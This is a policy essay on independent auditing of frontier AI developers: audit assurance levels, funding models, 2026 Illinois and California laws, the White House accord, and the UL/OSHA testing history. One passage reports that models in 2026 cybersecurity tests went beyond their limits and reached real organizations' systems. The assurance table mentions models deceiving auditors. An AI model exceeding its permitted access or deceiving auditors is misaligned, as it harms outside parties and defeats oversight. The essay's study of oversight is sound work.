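| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Gray-box access, records of computing use, safety documents and staff across the company | More errors, including some in company-wide practices | Expected by mid-2026 |
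| AAL-3, high | Several years | The internals of all models, with authority to examine any area of concern | Subtle errors and possible deception | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The company's systems, hardware and governance in full | Active attempts to deceive the auditor | Not yet feasible |

At AAL-1 the auditor runs its own private tests and accepts the company's statements about how it trained the model. At AAL-2 it also repeats a sample of the company's internal tests to check whether they happened as described. It can also compile a statistical signature of the model to help confirm that customers are using the model it audited.

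Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They count an early METR review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks among the first AAL-1 audits. METR's later study of Anthropic's research had several features of AAL-2, such as staff interviews and data on computing power, but it addressed one question rather than the company's overall risk.

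Even a deep audit goes out of date. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* notes that a model can answer the same question differently because of an update, a changed setting or chance, so evaluators have to keep repeating their tests. Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit's findings lapse automatically when an important assumption behind them stops being true. These are sensible responses to products that change every few weeks, but they also mean more paid work for auditors.

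The choice of level could create even more work. Suppose an AAL-1 audit takes four weeks and an AAL-2 audit takes 26, with invented staffing of three and eight people respectively. The AAL-1 audit needs 12 person-weeks and the AAL-2 audit needs 208, about 17 times as many. Annual AAL-2 audits of ten developers would then occupy about 45 people full-time, which is close to the highest estimate of METR's entire staff. Moving up one level could raise demand far more than adding a few developers to the list. But a higher level is also the obvious remedy for abstraction errors, so an auditor with no interest in new business might recommend it too.

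### Which recommendations would help the authors

Four of the paper's eight recommendations would clearly bring auditors work or money. Governments would require audits when they buy AI systems. They would also resolve insurers' questions about AI risks and require developers who sell to the government to carry explicit insurance cover. Insurers would probably want audits before issuing the policies. Philanthropists, governments and developers would fund research to make AAL-3 and AAL-4 feasible, and leading developers would take part in early pilots.

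Two recommendations would mainly constrain auditors. In the first, companies, donors, investors and insurers would fund published analysis of audit quality. In the second, policymakers would create an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB, which oversees the accountants who audit American public companies. The government would give final approval to the nonprofit's standards. The nonprofit could punish a bad auditor by revoking its accreditation.

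Accreditation could help or restrain the authors' employers. Brundage and colleagues want "the AI evaluation ecosystem" to set up the accreditation programme, with several tiers of certificate and endorsements for particular specialities. That ecosystem consists largely of the existing evaluators. If they set the criteria before there is a body to audit the auditors, they may write rules they already satisfy. The new body could revise the criteria later, but it might hesitate to disqualify the best-known firms in its first year.

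Kalkar and colleagues suggest a better way to admit newcomers, using proficiency tests like those that forensic laboratories use. An accredited outside body would run the tests, and some would be hidden in routine work so that evaluators don't know which cases are tests. An unknown evaluator could pass a test that a famous one failed, as the practical examination in the earlier example was meant to allow.

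The paper's other recommendation is legal protection, or a "safe harbor", for people who test models in good faith. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites earlier findings that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. Brundage and colleagues would protect auditors only if they followed established best practices. That condition discourages careless testing, but it also gives the people who write the best practices some say over who receives protection.

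Some of the paper's independence rules would burden the organizations its authors work for. Brundage and colleagues call for mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and standard contract terms that make it harder for developers to shop for a friendly auditor. They also want cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. If the period were two years (an invented figure), a researcher who left Anthropic for METR might have to wait that long before auditing Anthropic, and much of the researcher's useful knowledge would be out of date by then. Someone who only wanted more business for evaluators would have little reason to propose this.

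The case that Brundage and colleagues make for private auditors deserves more scepticism. They argue that most governments struggle to hire and keep enough experts, and that private auditors can move faster. Yet the British AI Security Institute is several times the size of Apollo Research, and Brundage and colleagues themselves credit the British and American institutes with finding safety problems that developers then fixed before release. Governments can apparently do this work when they pay for it, though few have. Brundage and colleagues also argue, separately from staffing, that a government that writes the rules, enforces them and performs all the audits would hold too much power over AI. They would have it supervise private auditors instead.

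### AVERI's choice of role

AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, set out to create standards for AI audits, according to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*. Brundage said this was because AI lacked rigorous standards comparable to those in cybersecurity. AVERI is not known to have audited a developer. This matters because an institute that sold audits would earn more whenever a developer or legislator accepted its advice to move up a level.

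AVERI accepts free use of developers' models but no cash from them, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). This policy is close to METR's and leaves AVERI with a similar, probably modest, dependence on developers. AVERI also gains standing if people adopt its assurance levels, and its staff have the skills to start auditing later. A public commitment to stay out of auditing for some years would remove most of the remaining doubt about its independence, but would also keep some of the field's few experts from doing audits.

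### Who should pay

Brundage and colleagues concede that evaluators depend on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding, and that this can create conflicts of interest. They cite the accounting failures at Enron and Wirecard as examples of the risk when an auditor gets most of its revenue from a few large clients. An AI auditor paid by developers can hardly avoid relying on a few clients. The EU Code's drafters had only 5 to 15 companies in mind, so even an auditor that worked for all of them would have few clients.

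The paper doesn't reject payment by the audited company, known as "auditee pays". It notes that companies already pay for product certification in markets where customers avoid untested goods. It still calls for urgent work on alternatives. Each proposed alternative reduces dependence on the audited company but creates a different problem.

Philanthropy is the simplest source of funding, and METR already relies on it. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* argues that donations are too unpredictable and too small to support a whole industry. METR's recent fundraising suggests that size is now less of a problem for the best-known evaluator, though perhaps not for the others. Donors can also lose interest, or prefer evaluators who share their view of which risks matter.

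Tech Policy Press proposes that developers pay into an AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum would bring its founding members together and provide the first money. Pooling the money weakens the link between one developer's payment and one evaluator's report, especially if the developer can't choose the evaluator. But if contributions are voluntary, developers could stop paying when the reports embarrass them. The people running a fund started through the developers' trade body might also prefer evaluators that the whole industry finds tolerable.

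A compulsory levy would stop developers from walking away. Kalkar and colleagues propose a law that would make companies pay in advance, on a sliding scale based on how much work their models require. A fund administrator would choose and pay the evaluator. Developers and evaluators would have no role in governing the administrator, and a separate public body would approve its budget and fees. The administrator would also keep a reserve for retests and responses to incidents, which neither the funders nor the original evaluator could block.

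The arrangement has precedents. American drug companies have paid fees towards government review of their products since 1992, and researchers tried pooled payment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. But a legislature would have to pass it, probably against opposition from the companies that would pay. The administrator would also become the evaluators' most important customer, so they might try to please it instead of the developers. And it would have to judge what a good test should cost while staying independent of the people most likely to know.

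Kalkar and colleagues all belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and two of the four also work for Humane Intelligence, a company in the same field. They want evaluations to cover everyday uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and they want part of the fund to support new entrants. Both changes could bring work to organizations like theirs. They argue that a focus on catastrophes lets developers set the agenda and neglects both more common harms and the needs of organizations that use AI. METR or SecureBio could reply that a rare catastrophe deserves more attention than a common mistake. Whoever sets the scope of compulsory tests decides which group of evaluators gets most of the money, even if an impartial administrator distributes it.

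A developer could also fund its evaluator through a trust. Meta initially put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about the company's decisions on users' posts. Meta can't simply take the money back, so the board has some freedom to disagree with the company. But as Kalkar and colleagues point out, the board still relies on Meta to top up the trust. An evaluator would face the same uncertainty as its endowment ran down.

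Insurers could pay for audits or require them before offering cover. They have a financial reason to want accurate findings, because a lenient audit could leave them paying for an accident. Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers exclude AI-related harms altogether, and they hope audits will supply the data needed to price the risk. They suggest insurers could use the AI Underwriting Company's proposed standard to offer better terms to businesses that use audited models. Two of the paper's authors work for that company, so this is one of the places where the paper's advice most closely fits an author's business.

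However, an insurer's financial interest in preventing damage ends at its policy limit. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, and the developer's policy pays out at most $500 million. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the insurer's expected loss is only $500,000. An audit that removed the danger would be worth 200 times as much to the public as to the insurer. Insurers may therefore pay for good checks on frequent, limited harms, such as an AI agent deleting a customer's files, but they have much less reason to pay for checks on the catastrophic risks that METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio look for.

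### When the test itself causes harm

Rules about payment and publication protect an evaluator's findings from the developer, but people outside the contract can also need protection from the evaluation. In 2026, during cybersecurity tests run with the contractor Irregular, models went beyond the intended limits and reached real organizations' systems. These incidents don't by themselves show that Irregular was at fault, since a developer and a contractor may share the work of setting up a test.

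SecureBio's account of AEF-1 discusses this kind of harm only under sensitive information, where the concern is that a report might spread hazardous knowledge. That emphasis makes sense for an evaluator of biological risks. But a cybersecurity evaluator gives a model software tools and asks it to break into a computer, so mistakes can hurt people before anyone writes a report.

Some suitable controls already exist for another purpose. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends terms for evaluators who work inside a developer, including the minimum necessary permissions, activity logs, detection of unusual behaviour, and procedures for handling incidents and withdrawing access. These terms protect the developer from careless or dishonest evaluators. Evaluators could apply most of them to the model under test. A standard such as AEF-1 could then place five duties on any evaluator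 that tests models able to act on their own:

- **Containment.** Before the test, someone who did not build the test environment confirms that the model cannot reach real systems.
- **Supervision.** Staff watch what the model does and can stop it at once.
- **Notice.** The evaluator promptly warns the developer, the affected organization and any responsible regulator.
- **Responsibility.** The contract names who configures the network and who pays for damage.
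- **Outside investigation.** Someone other than the developer and the evaluator establishes what went wrong.

The duty to warn might conflict with an evaluator's contract. OpenAI's 2025 terms treated the outputs of unreleased models as confidential, so an evaluator under similar terms might hesitate to show a victim what the model had done. Standard contracts should make an exception for warnings to people at risk. The evaluator could leave out details of the model that the victim doesn't need.

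Safe harbors need a similar limit. Brundage and colleagues say legal protection for auditors should avoid a "liability gap", and these incidents show why. An evaluator needs protection from a developer that wants to punish it for finding a flaw. But if the same law stopped an injured outsider from claiming compensation, the evaluator would have less reason to spend money on containment.

Kalkar and colleagues would let an oversight body pause an evaluator's new assignments after serious or repeated failures and review the evaluator's right to operate. They designed that penalty for poor evaluations, but it would suit poor containment equally well. A regulator would have to apply it to the developer's part of the work too. Otherwise, developers could hand their riskiest tests to contractors and let the contractors take the blame.

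Evaluators have less incentive to write containment duties than to write rules about access. Containment costs them money, and the organizations that a runaway test might damage don't take part when the AI Evaluator Forum drafts a standard. Outsiders could reasonably ask to join the drafting. They would also need to guard against overly strict rules, since requiring every evaluator to own an expensive, certified test facility would favour large contractors over small nonprofits. A shared facility, perhaps paid for by a levy on developers, would let small evaluators meet the same containment standard.

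## Audit laws and pledges in the United States in 2026

In 2026, before evaluators had agreed on a standard, American legislators and the White House produced four measures on outside checks of AI companies. Only Illinois's SB 315 requires a developer to hire an auditor. California's SB 813 offers official recognition to auditors that meet state criteria, and its companion, AB 1405, requires auditors to register. The White House accord of 29 September is a voluntary promise by six companies. Under all four, developers can still choose and pay their own auditors.

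| | SB 315 (Illinois) | SB 813 (California) | AB 1405 (California) | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside check | Compulsory yearly audit of large developers from 2028 | None required | None required, but rules for audits of compliance with state law | Promise of independent assessments |
| Who may do it | Auditors with expertise in AI safety | Any auditor; the state designates some as qualified | Only registered auditors, from 2029 | An "auditor or evaluator" |
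| Independence | No financial interest in the developer | Fees at market rates and never tied to results; no operational or management dependence | No interest likely to impair independence; no auditing one's own work | "Independent", without a definition |
| Who learns the findings | State officials, and the public in redacted form | No rule on findings | The audited company | A committee of the company's board |
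| Who can remove a bad auditor | Apparently nobody | A state agency can withdraw the designation | A state agency, with a separate process for accountants | The company |

### Illinois makes the audit compulsory

Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, became law in July. Its audit rule covers companies that develop the most advanced models and earned more than $500 million in the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Each company must publish a "frontier AI framework", a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. California and New York require similar plans but not independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

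The audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later. Each year the developer hires an independent auditor and must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published, according to Wilson Sonsini. The auditor reports on whether the developer complied with the framework rules and makes recommendations. A summary and a redacted report must be published within 30 days, and the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency also receive the results, according to Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments.

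Illinois auditors gain a statutory right to materials, whereas METR's researchers saw only what Anthropic agreed to show them. It is less clear whether "materials" includes an unreleased model on which the auditor could run its own tests. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that a developer must separately disclose how far third-party evaluators took part in its assessments of catastrophic risk. A developer could meet this requirement by truthfully reporting that they took no part.

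According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have technical expertise in AI safety. Accounting firms and evaluators such as METR may have to bid together to meet both requirements. A new firm could also qualify by hiring both auditors and AI safety experts.

The ban on a financial interest would exclude an auditor that owned shares in the developer, but it may not cover a consultancy with large contracts elsewhere in the company. Davis Wright Tremaine does, however, also mention screening for conflicts of interest. The developer can still replace a strict auditor the following year, though publication makes this less harmful because a change of auditor after a critical report would be easy to notice.

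A bigger weakness is that the auditor checks each developer against a plan the developer wrote. Suppose one developer promises to test every model for help with biological weapons before release, and another promises "appropriate" testing. The auditor can easily catch the first developer breaking its promise, but the second has committed to almost nothing. Illinois limits this problem by prescribing the subjects a plan must cover, and the auditor can criticize a vague plan in its recommendations, but the developer that makes the more specific promise still runs a greater risk of failing its audit.

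The fines are small for companies of this size. According to Carahsoft, the maximum is $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest developer covered, and $3 million for each later one. An embarrassing public report would probably worry a developer more than a fine. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law.

It isn't clear who drafted the audit clause. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) describes the bill's sponsorship as broadly bipartisan, but that doesn't show whether an evaluator or a developer suggested the wording.

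### Fathom and private verification

SB 813's origins are better documented. Senator Jerry McNerney wrote the bill, and the California Senate Rules Committee (2026) names the nonprofit Fathom as its "source", the legislature's term for a bill's outside sponsor. Fathom was promoting private verification, in which the state approves private organizations to check AI systems instead of inspecting them itself.

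The first draft, from March 2025, went much further than the law that Governor Newsom signed. It would have had California's Attorney General designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models. A developer whose model was certified would have been immune from civil lawsuits over harm the model caused, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2025). Certification would have been voluntary, with immunity as the incentive.

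Under this design, the state wouldn't have needed to recruit hundreds of specialists, and a private body could have changed its tests as soon as models changed, without waiting for legislators. But people injured by a certified model would have lost their claim for damages. The certifying bodies would also have competed for customers who all wanted the same certificate, so a lenient body could have attracted the most business.

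Legislators weakened the inducement in stages. By May 2025, a certificate would only have created a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to rebut, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee (2025). A January 2026 draft placed the renamed "independent verification organizations", or IVOs, under a new state commission. That commission would later have written minimum and advanced standards, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), contains no commission and no presumption. It makes an audit that met an approved standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome of a lawsuit over harm.

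These changes may have cost the verifiers a lot, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance each year of losing a $500 million lawsuit, which is an expected loss of $10 million a year. Full immunity would be worth up to $10 million a year to the developer. If the presumption halved its chance of losing, a certificate would be worth $5 million. If a good audit is only helpful evidence and lowers the chance by a tenth, it is worth $1 million. A verifier can't charge more than its certificate is worth to the customer, so the final version greatly lowered the most that verifiers could charge.

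SB 813 now gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating IVOs, but it does not require any company to hire one. In his statement on the signing, Senator Jerry McNerney described the law as "establishing independent, third-party evaluations", which overstates what a voluntary scheme does. He also said California was acting because Washington was "unable or unwilling to do so".

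The law's independence test closely resembles the one in the EU Code of Practice, but it covers only "operational or management dependence", not financial dependence. A separate criterion on financial ties lets an IVO take payment from the company it assesses at "reasonable market rates", as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the results. An IVO that earned 80% of its income from one developer would almost certainly fail the Code's test, but it could still qualify in California if it persuaded the agency that the money did not affect its judgement.

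Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on funding changes relevant to its independence. It can redact the report, but must describe and justify what it removed. The agency must write procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation. Possible grounds include misrepresentation, conflicts of interest and cybersecurity lapses. An IVO that loses its designation under SB 813 would lose an official endorsement of its expertise but could continue auditing.

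It therefore matters a good deal who advises the agency on the criteria. The agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. It should consult auditors, unions and consumer groups "as appropriate". Developers' engineers are thus guaranteed places, while evaluators take part only if the agency includes them as safety experts or chooses to consult them. The agency must also consider standards that auditors and developers have already published, so a document such as AEF-1 could become part of the official criteria. The agency makes the final decision, as the AI Office does in Europe.

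### Could Fathom or its funders profit?

SB 813 lets companies, nonprofits and academic institutions apply to become IVOs. It does not exclude organizations that sponsored it, so Fathom could apply if it built the necessary expertise, though this doesn't show that it plans to. Fathom's most certain gain is in reputation, because California has adopted a version of its idea and other states may ask for its advice.

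Fathom's donors could also have conflicts of interest. A donor with shares in an auditing company could profit if that company were officially designated, and a donor with shares in a developer could have profited from the immunity in SB 813's first draft. Checking for these conflicts would take a list of Fathom's donors and their investments, which SB 813 doesn't require a sponsor to publish. Fathom could remove the doubt about its own role by promising not to seek designation or take a stake in an IVO.

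The same question applies to other supporters. Omidyar Network (2026), which makes both grants and investments, wrote to legislators that SB 813 and AB 1405 formed a "thoughtful and durable framework". It may have no stake in any auditor, but an organization that invests could easily disclose whether it has one when it endorses a bill that affects auditors.

### California's register of auditors

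Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote AB 1405. She and Senator Jerry McNerney amended their bills to work together, according to his office's *Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan Partner on AI Safety Standards and Verification*. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering, according to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Such an audit assesses internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. SecureBio's tests of what a model knows about viruses would probably fall outside the definition unless they formed part of a compliance audit.

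To register, an auditor provides its name, any accreditations, a short description of its services and an operating procedure that identifies the standards it uses. Registration involves no examination, so a new firm can enter easily if it can afford the fee. The agency may charge no more than the reasonable cost of running the scheme. The California Senate Appropriations Committee (2025) reported that the agency had estimated this cost at $5 million to $10 million a year for the July 2025 draft. If 50 auditors registered (a hypothetical number) and split the lower figure equally, each would pay $100,000 a year. Accenture could easily afford that, but a small nonprofit might not register. The enacted scheme may cost less, and legislators could subsidize it.

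The rules on conduct are stricter than those on entry:

- An auditor may not have a financial, business or employment relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, though a reasonable audit fee doesn't count on its own.
- It may not audit a system or process that it largely designed or operated for the same company.
- It may not assign anyone who had a major role in the audited work as the company's employee during the previous 12 months.
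- Nobody may seek or negotiate a job with the company while working on its audit.

The second rule deals with part of the problem in the Gray Swan dispute. It would bar a firm that built a testing system for a developer from auditing that system. The rule might not cover a standard product such as Shade, which Gray Swan did not design for one customer, but the general ban on business relationships could apply to its sale.

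Bauer-Kahan's bill originally would have barred auditors from working for an audited company until 12 months after the audit. Under the final text, an auditor can apply for a job at the company within days of finishing a lenient audit. The longer ban would have made recruitment harder, but a ban that ends with the contract still leaves auditors tempted to please a future employer.

Licensed accountants and their firms can satisfy the rules on independence and reporting by following their own profession's standards. If the agency decides that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates. The agency can investigate other auditors itself and, after giving them notice and a chance to correct the problem, remove them from the register.

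The exemption spares accounting firms a second set of rules, which is sensible if their existing rules protect the public equally well. It also gives them an advantage over specialist evaluators, who must learn the new system and answer to a new regulator. Accountancy rules require competence, but the board's investigators may struggle to judge whether an audit team understood a test for dangerous biological knowledge.

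AB 1405 requires a registered auditor to give its report to the audited company and to describe any gaps in the evidence or access it received, but does not require the report to be published. A developer that volunteered for an audit in California could therefore keep a bad result private, which it could not do with a compulsory audit in Illinois. Auditors' employees and members of the public can report misconduct, and an auditor may not punish an employee for doing so.

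At least one auditing company wanted to be regulated. BABL AI strongly supported the bill in April 2025, according to *BABL AI Supports California's Groundbreaking AI Auditor Enrollment Bill* (Werner, 2025) on the company's website. A register would impose costs on BABL AI but would also help it stand out from competitors that didn't register. An honest auditor tired of losing customers to careless competitors would welcome the bill for the same reason.

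The Business Software Alliance (2025) opposed an earlier draft on behalf of software companies. At a hearing on another draft, the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature" and warned that a register without clear standards "will breed distrust", according to Citizen Portal. The head of the Transparency Coalition, a group that supported the bill, called it "a good first step". The Chamber's concern was reasonable, because customers could mistake a registration number for proof of quality. The final law requires the agency to publish a disclaimer and directs auditors to follow widely recognized standards where suitable ones exist, but there are still few for the most advanced models.

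### A one-page accord

The White House accord is less detailed than any of the state laws. The leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder came to the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

Each signatory promised four layers of control: internal monitoring of its models, a team that checks the monitoring, an outside assessor, and an independent board committee to receive the reports. The assessor examines whether the controls "are operating as intended", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Because the company decides what its controls are intended to do, weak controls could pass if they work as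 designed.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The accord also sets no qualifications for the assessor and contains no promise to publish findings. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" allows accounting firms, consultancies and specialist nonprofits to do the work. Trump told reporters that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing", according to ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord "a significant positive step".

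Suppliers soon commented on the accord. In November, the accounting firm EY published advice for company directors in Smith, Link and colleagues' *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (2026). A day or two later, Fortune ran an opinion article by Desai (2026), *Schellman CEO*, with a headline about the accord's "giant loophole" and a subtitle about who audits the AI auditors. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, and a note above the article discloses that it discusses services her company provides. Schellman would benefit if companies had to use accredited assessors. Even so, the accord's failure to address qualifications is a real gap, which readers can confirm by reading its single page.

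### Do developers want an audit they can steer?

OpenAI has endorsed the framework shared by the California, New York and Illinois laws as the basis for a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. MultiState describes Illinois's compulsory audit as going further than the other two states' laws, so OpenAI's endorsement may not cover it. By signing the accord, OpenAI and Anthropic committed to outside assessment. According to IANS, the accord's text adds that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

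Developers have good reasons to support outside checks. Customers and investors may trust an auditor more than a press release, and one predictable national rule would be cheaper to follow than fifty different state rules. Developers' leaders may also believe the technology is dangerous and want competitors to take the same precautions.

A sceptic would point out that developers keep a lot of control. They choose the auditor under all four texts. In Illinois they write the plan that the auditor checks, in California their engineers must be included in the working groups, and under the accord they meet to establish the standards. A company that expected regulation might prefer this kind of audit to an inspection by a government institute. Some evaluators might prefer it too, since they would get the work. Evaluators and developers could then agree on a rule that suits them both, while the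 public, which bears the risk, has the least influence.

Some details don't fit this suspicion. Illinois requires publication and access to unredacted material, which a developer seeking a harmless audit would rather avoid. Its $500 million threshold also exempts small companies, so large developers can't use the audit rule to burden start-ups. A developer's willingness to accept an auditor chosen by a regulator, or to pay into a fund it didn't control, would be better evidence of its motives. None of the four texts includes either measure.

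### The first deadlines

By December 2026 the accord was moving faster than the laws. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials met the signatories on 3 December, with SpaceX representing xAI, which it now owns, and that the White House announced dates for several promises. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to aim for a first meeting of the board committees by 31 January 2027. OpenAI had already presented its November agreements with four assessors as fulfilling the accord.

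On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a federal coordinating body. It was due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). That deadline falls at about the beginning of February.

The state schemes have longer timetables. California's SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state's criteria for IVOs are due a year later. Illinois's audits begin in January 2028, a year before California will issue its first registration numbers, so people won't yet be able to look up Illinois's auditors in California's register when the audits start.

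The order of the accord's deadlines is also awkward, because signatories have until 31 January to put minimum standards for their internal controls in place, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors who will assess those controls. An auditor hired on time could use that month to press for demanding standards, or could find that the companies had already set them without its input.

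## Product safety testing: Underwriters Laboratories and the ASME boiler code

Auditors come before standards under the White House accord, but in American product testing the standards came first, and Underwriters Laboratories (UL), one of the testers, wrote many of them. UL, then a nonprofit, sold tests against its own safety standards for electrical equipment, while federal workplace rules named it as an approved tester. It is the closest historical parallel to an AI evaluator that helps write a testing rule. In another American case, a company went further and used its position on a boiler-safety committee to damage a competitor.

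### How UL's mark became a requirement

UL Solutions, the company that now runs UL's testing business, traces its history to 1894 and a nonprofit called the Underwriters Electrical Bureau. Underwriters assess risks for insurance companies, which lose money when faulty wiring starts a fire. Officials who enforced local fire and electrical codes came to rely on independent laboratories such as UL to determine which equipment was safe. Insurers that covered manufacturers against lawsuits also wanted products tested.

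Congress created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) in 1970, and the agency drew its fire and electrical rules from the private codes that local officials already used. By the 1980s, 23 provisions of those rules named UL, another laboratory called Factory Mutual (FM), or both. Thirteen accepted approval only from those two laboratories, according to OSHA's explanation in the Federal Register (1988). For example, a vehicle carrying explosives could use only a fire extinguisher that UL or FM had approved. The other ten named UL and FM alongside "nationally recognized" laboratories, but OSHA had never defined that term, so a rival had no way to show that it qualified.

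OSHA estimated that the testing its rules required was worth $70 million to $100 million a year. About $50 million of that went to UL and $5 million to FM. Other independent laboratories together earned $5 million to $10 million, and manufacturers' own laboratories accounted for the rest. OSHA's wording made it harder for other laboratories to catch up with UL, but it wasn't the only reason for UL's lead. The same tests also satisfied insurers and local codes, and some manufacturers had worked with UL since long before OSHA existed. OSHA also found little pressure to keep fees down, because testing was such a small part of a product's cost that manufacturers would pay even a large increase.

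The text clearly favoured UL more than worker safety required, since OSHA later defined a competent laboratory without naming one. It is less clear that UL had asked for this. OSHA's account mentions no request, and at a hearing in 1984 UL's representative said, "We don't want to be singled out, named. Take it out." FM told the same hearing that many other laboratories were qualified. Officials may have named the testers they knew. Legislators who know only METR could make the same mistake without any lobbying from METR.

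### MET Laboratories and the 1988 rule

Leonard Frier founded MET Laboratories in 1959 and tried to enter the certification business in 1970. Compliance Engineering's *Lenny and Goliath* (1995) tells the story with obvious sympathy for him. OSHA published a procedure for approving laboratories in 1973 but never put it into practice. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, complained to OSHA in 1976 and 1977. MET sued in 1982. In the settlement, OSHA conceded that it had "unintentionally created" anti-competitive effects and promised to remove the two names and set up a workable procedure.

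OSHA then missed its own deadline by years. MET sued again in 1987, and Judge Joseph Young ordered the agency to finish the rule within 120 days. The rule, published on 12 April 1988, replaced the two names with the general term "nationally recognized testing laboratory" and finally defined it. A laboratory had to:

- have the staff, equipment and written procedures to test each type of product it approved;
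- inspect factories and check how its mark was used, to the extent each product required;
- be completely independent of the products' manufacturers and sellers, and of the employers who had to use tested equipment;
- produce unbiased reports and handle complaints fairly.

OSHA visits each applicant, publishes a preliminary finding and gives the public 60 days to comment. Recognition lasts five years and covers only the types of equipment that OSHA has assessed, so a small laboratory can qualify to test only safety cans. The rule sets no minimum size or number of past tests. OSHA expected 25 to 50 laboratories to apply, at a combined cost of less than $235,000 a year, or under $10,000 each.

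OSHA considered letting laboratories declare themselves qualified. Commenters warned that incompetent laboratories would abuse this, and that an employer buying a labelled product couldn't tell a good laboratory from a bad one. OSHA therefore kept the power to revoke recognition. Before revoking it, OSHA must give the laboratory a chance to correct the problem. The laboratory can then ask for a hearing, at which OSHA must prove its case.

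Rivals also needed access to testing standards, without which recognition would have been much less useful. UL had developed most of the standards in use, but they had become national standards under the American National Standards Institute, and the rule let any recognized laboratory use them. One prospective applicant told OSHA that it used only these standards because, unlike UL, it didn't write its own.

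AI evaluators can't share their tests as easily, because a developer can train a model on published questions until its score no longer reflects what it can do. SecureBio keeps some of its questions private for this reason. A manufacturer that studies a published test for fire extinguishers, by contrast, will mostly build a better extinguisher. A regulator that wanted to open the market to new AI evaluators might need to share private tests with them under confidentiality rules, or build its own tests.

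Under the independence rule, manufacturers still chose their laboratory and paid its fees, and OSHA relied on its own supervision to keep laboratories honest. Opening the market therefore solved the problem of favouritism towards UL, but it did not remove the conflict of interest created by having the auditee pay.

### Seven years of temporary recognition

OSHA recognized UL and FM for five years without making them apply. If it had withdrawn their status while it reviewed applications, employers would have had nowhere to get the approved equipment the law required. MET had to apply, and OSHA recognized it on 16 May 1989. Compliance Engineering reported that MET's certification staff had grown from one to 25 by 1992.

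But MET faced limits that UL did not. OSHA's approval of MET covered only its Baltimore laboratory and a list of specific standards, so MET needed OSHA's permission to move work to its other sites. Meanwhile, UL opened facilities in Hong Kong, Taiwan and Japan and started new testing programmes. UL and FM's temporary status was due to end in mid-1993, but the rule extended it automatically while OSHA considered their renewal applications. MET sued for the third time in January 1994.

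In *Met Laboratories, Inc. v. Reich* (1995), the US District Court for the District of Maryland gave MET part of what it wanted. Judge Young found that OSHA's delay was not unreasonable enough to justify stripping UL and FM of their status, but he ordered OSHA to remove the remaining references to them, speed up its review, and stop extending temporary recognition to their new facilities and services.

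According to Compliance Engineering, an OSHA auditor had privately warned that several of UL's programmes, some of which relied on manufacturers' own test data, seemed to go beyond what the agency allowed. A month after the ruling, OSHA issued *Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories; Clarification of the Types of Programs and Procedures* (1995), which let laboratories accept manufacturers' data under certain conditions, as long as the laboratory made the final decision. OSHA recognized UL in June.

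Compliance Engineering presents this as changing the rules to suit UL. A more charitable reading is possible, since nobody had shown that UL's programmes endangered anyone and the new interpretation applied to every laboratory. Still, an established tester can influence a rule without sitting on any committee, because a regulator that depends on the tester will hesitate to declare the tester's usual practice illegal. The EU's AI Office could face the same difficulty if it decided that METR's free use of developers' models made METR dependent on those developers.

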